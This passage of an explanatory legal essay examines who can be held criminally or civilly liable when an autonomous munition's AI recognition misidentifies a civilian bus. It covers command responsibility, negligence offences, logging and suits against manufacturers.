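Command responsibility does not make a commander liable for a munition as if it were a subordinate, because the doctrine depends on a crime committed by someone else. A crime requires a guilty mind, which a recogniser does not have, and the Rome Statute applies only to natural persons. The UN experts also agreed in their guiding principles that accountability cannot pass to machines and that states should not anthropomorphise these weapons.

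The doctrine therefore applies only when a human user commits a crime. If the operator honestly believed that the bus was a troop carrier, the operator committed no crime, and Article 28 does not apply to the company commander, however careless the commander was. An interface that misleads the operator can protect the commander too.

Some lawyers would extend the doctrine by treating the relationship between commander and weapon as similar to the one between commander and soldier. Bo and colleagues describe a proposal by Buchan and Tsagourias under which a commander has effective control of an autonomous weapon while able to monitor it constantly, change its instructions and abort its mission. The commander would also have a duty to keep up with the technology, and might be negligent for not installing an update that makes the weapon more accurate.

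If control requires constant monitoring, a commander could avoid liability under Article 28 by launching a munition that nobody can monitor, because the commander would have no control over it. A duty to update could also put an untested version into use. A better duty would be to find out which version the Army has tested in the conditions the unit faces.

*Command Responsibility*, by the US Army lawyer Matthew Miller, instead uses the doctrine as a standard for designing weapons. Miller would require a weapon to be designed so that commanders can understand its capabilities and limits and explain them to their forces, restrict at least where and for how long it operates, and investigate anything unexpected it does. A commander would then be responsible for failing to train forces, restrict the weapon or investigate, even if nobody foresaw a particular strike.

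Miller's approach suits the platoon well, since it covers the two-day course and the search box. But if a state adopted it as a design standard, lawmakers would still have to make it a crime for commanders to negligently use a weapon they do not understand. Bo also warns against treating the commander's liability as a complete solution. Programmers, testers and data labellers also shape what the weapon attacks, and a commander has no authority over most of them.

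### Dereliction of duty and negligent killing

Military law already punishes carelessness. In the United States, a service member commits dereliction of duty by failing, even through negligence, to perform a duty they knew of or reasonably should have known of. The prosecution must first identify the duty. An order requiring operators to complete a failure drill every three months creates a clear duty, but general advice to "remain alert to automation bias" may not.

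A killing can also be a crime without any intention to kill. In American military law, simple negligence is enough for negligent homicide. Bo and colleagues quote the US manual for courts-martial, which defines simple negligence as a lack of the care that a "reasonably careful person" would have shown in the same circumstances. Other countries treat careless attacks as administrative or disciplinary matters, and a few punish some war crimes even if the accused was only negligent.

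These cases remain difficult even with a lower standard of proof for intent. The defence can argue that the operator was as careful as anyone with two days' training would have been. If ordinary soldiers misread the same screen in tests, the results support that defence and suggest that whoever approved the screen may be at fault. Negligence charges also depend largely on national authorities. The enemy cannot prosecute soldiers for acts of war that comply with IHL, so the careless operator's own army will usually decide whether to bring a case. It may prefer to reprimand the operator because a trial would expose its own training to scrutiny.

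### Four versions of the strike on the bus

Suppose the platoon's munition labels a village bus as an armoured vehicle and hits it, killing 12 passengers. Blowing snow hides most of the bus in the live picture, so the operator has to rely almost entirely on the label. The predictions below are for a single munition and assume that nobody wanted to hit civilians.

| Version | Rome Statute | "Wilfully" under Protocol I | Military offence |
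|---|---|---|---|
| The screen gave no warning | No crime | No crime | Unlikely for the platoon |
| The screen gave a warning that the operator did not understand | No crime | No crime | Possible if the course had explained the warning |
| The commander saw and understood the warning, and launched | Unlikely unless a civilian hit was practically certain | Possible, for recklessness | Likely if there was no urgent need |
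| The commander knew that the crew was untrained | Unlikely | Possible but hard to prove | Likely |

If the screen, the course and the instructions all failed to mention snow, the operator and the commander simply made a mistake. Article 32 protects them, and they accepted no risk because they knew of none. A military court might still convict them if they had ignored other information, such as a scout's report that the bus was running. Otherwise, investigators should examine the people who tested and issued the munition.

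**A warning the operator did not understand.** Suppose the screen showed "Input novelty: 0.97" in amber before launch. The commander was not looking at it, and the operator took the number for a measure of image quality. Neither learned of the danger from the warning, so this is no more a war crime than the first version. Whether the operator was negligent depends on the training. If an instructor had explained the number and told everyone to stop above 0.9, the operator neglected a clear duty. If nobody had explained it, most careful soldiers would have made the same mistake.

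If a soldier deliberately avoids finding out what a warning means, judges may conclude that the soldier had guessed the truth, which brings the case closer to recklessness.

**The commander saw and understood a warning.** In this case, the tablet displayed "Do not launch: recognition untested in snow and near civilian vehicles." The commander's liability would be direct, because the commander authorised the attack. Under the Protocol, the prosecution could argue that the commander foresaw the danger to civilians and accepted it. The reason for the launch would then matter a great deal. Judges might find the risk justified if the commander was about to lose the platoon to three approaching tanks, but not if the commander wanted to try the new weapon.

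A conviction at the ICC is less likely. A commander who hoped to hit a tank did not intend to attack civilians, and knowing that the munition was untested is not the same as knowing that it would hit a bus. The proportionality crime is also hard to apply, because it mainly covers civilians harmed near a military target, and here the munition attacked the bus itself. In a military court, launching against written advice is strong evidence of negligence, and if a higher command had forbidden launches after that message, the launch was also disobedience.

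Suppose a commander knew that an operator had missed the training course and learned the controls from a friend, and the operator then mistakenly let a munition hit a bus. Article 28 of the Rome Statute would be little help in prosecuting the commander, because the operator made an honest mistake and so committed no crime for which the commander could be held responsible. Even if the operator had let the munition hit the bus deliberately, the commander's knowledge that the operator was untrained would not by itself show that the commander knew a war crime was about to be committed.

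The better case concerns the commander's own decision to put an untrained person in charge of the stop button. That decision probably breaches a duty, and if a trained operator would have stopped the attack in time, the breach contributed to the deaths. To establish recklessness, the prosecution would also have to prove that the commander foresaw civilian deaths and accepted them. A commander who thought the munition was easy to use may not have done so. If brigade headquarters ordered the company to use the weapon before any training course was available, the same investigation should cover the headquarters.

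### What logs can prove

The second and third versions differ in what people saw and understood, so a court needs a good record. Investigators in the Vincennes case could not recover what the captain had on his display. The log for the platoon's munition should therefore store the screen exactly as each user saw it, the age of the picture, the settings, the software version, every command and the time each message arrived.

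Such a log can protect an operator by showing that the picture was frozen, or that the stop command went out in time but never reached the munition. It cannot show that anyone understood a warning. If it reads "Warning displayed 14:03:10, acknowledged 14:03:12", the operator may only have pressed a button to clear the map. Test results from the training course and the operator's spoken reason for the launch are better evidence of understanding.

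A log also doesn't show why a neural network produced the label, which Bo and colleagues call an obstacle for investigators. Engineers can partly overcome it if they have the original image and the same software version, by running the image again and using a heat map to see which parts of the bus affected the label. This would help establish whether the makers could have foreseen the error, which is the important question in any case against them.

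The munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it has to send its log before impact. Jamming may prevent that, and the most suspicious strikes could leave the least complete records. A unit should at least keep all the data from the operator's and commander's tablets, in a form that neither the operator nor the commander can edit.

The United States and Britain have both argued that autonomous weapons could make investigations easier. This is plausible for a military's own investigators, but outsiders usually depend on what the state agrees to release. Bo and colleagues also report criticism that internal inquiries favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each strike as an isolated event. Treating strikes in isolation would be a particular problem with software. If ten platoons each strike a misidentified bus and a different office handles each case, nobody may notice that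 the same version of the recognition software caused all ten errors.

### Suing the manufacturer

A civil claim for damages does not require a guilty mind, so it might succeed where a prosecution fails. Families of some of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued in American courts. According to Judge Reinhardt's 1992 appeal opinion in *Koohi v. United States*, they sued the government for negligently operating the USS Vincennes and the manufacturers for design defects in its Aegis combat system.

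The plaintiffs lost their claims against both the US government and the manufacturers. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, has an exception for combat activities in wartime. The court held that this exception applied even when American forces hit the wrong target. It also rejected the claim against the manufacturers, reasoning that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against. The case ended without a trial on whether the large screens should have shown altitude.

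Manufacturers have another defence, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract had required. The Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

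The defence would be weaker for a confusing display than for the hatch. A contract that requires only an interface "readily understandable to trained operators" does not specify the position of the stop button or the wording of the warning. In *Boyle*'s example, a manufacturer can still be liable for leaving a safety feature out of an air conditioner if the government specified how much cooling it wanted but not how to build the machine. The defence also does not normally cover stock models, which include many small drones. A company that knew about poor results in snow and did not disclose them would fail the last part of the test. How a court classifies the fault may also matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* notes disputes over whether *Boyle* covers manufacturing defects as well as design defects, and an error that a network learned from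 its training pictures is not clearly either.

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court further narrowed contractors' protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. A Taliban operative who worked under the contractor Fluor at Bagram air base in Afghanistan had built a suicide bomb there with tools from his workplace. In 2016 he killed five people and badly injured Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army blamed Fluor for failing to supervise the man as its contract required. A lower court had blocked Hencely's suit because it arose from combat activities, but the justices let it proceed by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct at issue.

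Families of the bus passengers could now argue that the military chose to attack but did not choose to have an unreadable warning. The company would answer that *Hencely* concerned a soldier hurt on his own base, while *Koohi* concerned people in the path of American missiles. That difference may be enough to preserve *Koohi*, though both sides would have good arguments. The three dissenting justices feared trials in which lawyers demand sensitive documents and question commanders about wartime decisions. A suit over a weapon's display would make that problem worse, because the families could hardly prove a defect without the test records.

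A soldier injured by a munition by mistake is in a different position from the families on the bus, because the military did not deliberately direct force at that soldier. *Boyle* itself arose from a Marine's death, and the families of allied troops might also sue. American companies could therefore face more legal pressure to protect friendly forces from a bad display than to protect foreign civilians.

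### Engineers, officials and the nearest human

An engineer who knowingly helps another person commit a war crime can be guilty of complicity, and supplying the weapon can count as help. But complicity requires a crime, so the engineer is not an accomplice if the operator and the commander made honest mistakes.

Even where there is a crime, the engineer's link to it is hard to prove. War crimes law requires a connection to an armed conflict, but the engineer may have written the software years before the war. The design must also have contributed substantially to the crime. Under the Rome Statute, the engineer must have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and an engineer who builds a poor menu almost never has that purpose. Bo and colleagues see a stronger case if developers update the targeting software during the fighting or help to set the target types for particular attacks.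 A developer who learns that a unit is deliberately using the munition against civilians, and keeps tuning it for that unit, is at real risk.

Procurement officials who accept a badly designed screen to meet a deadline are even less likely to be guilty of a war crime. The legal scholar Paola Gaeta has suggested that people who seriously neglect a weapon's Article 36 review might be criminally responsible, but Bo presents this as a possibility, not settled law. Charges for ordinary offences are more realistic. An official who hides a failed weapon test may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and a manufacturer that falsifies a test record may be guilty of fraud.

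So the people with the most time to prevent an error are the hardest to punish for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose research Bo quotes, found a similar pattern in aviation. As automation took over more of the flying, people still held the pilot responsible, and after some accidents they blamed the nearest human operators for faults in supposedly foolproof technology. Bo sees the same tendency in some accidents with self-driving cars.

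The military record is more mixed. An Iranian court gave the longest sentence for shooting down flight 752 to the commander of the missile unit, as one would expect from Elish's argument. But nobody went to prison for the Vincennes shootdown or the Kunduz airstrike. Soldiers close to a strike may get most of the blame and still avoid a conviction, because they would be tried by the state that sent them.

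Blame falls on people low in the chain of command partly because of what gets recorded. The log captures the operator's two-second decision, while the decision to shorten the training course to two days may survive only in emails. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute, argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent institutional choices, not from the technology. An army could instead record who approved each screen, who waived each test and who set the length of the course, and give investigators those records along with the log.
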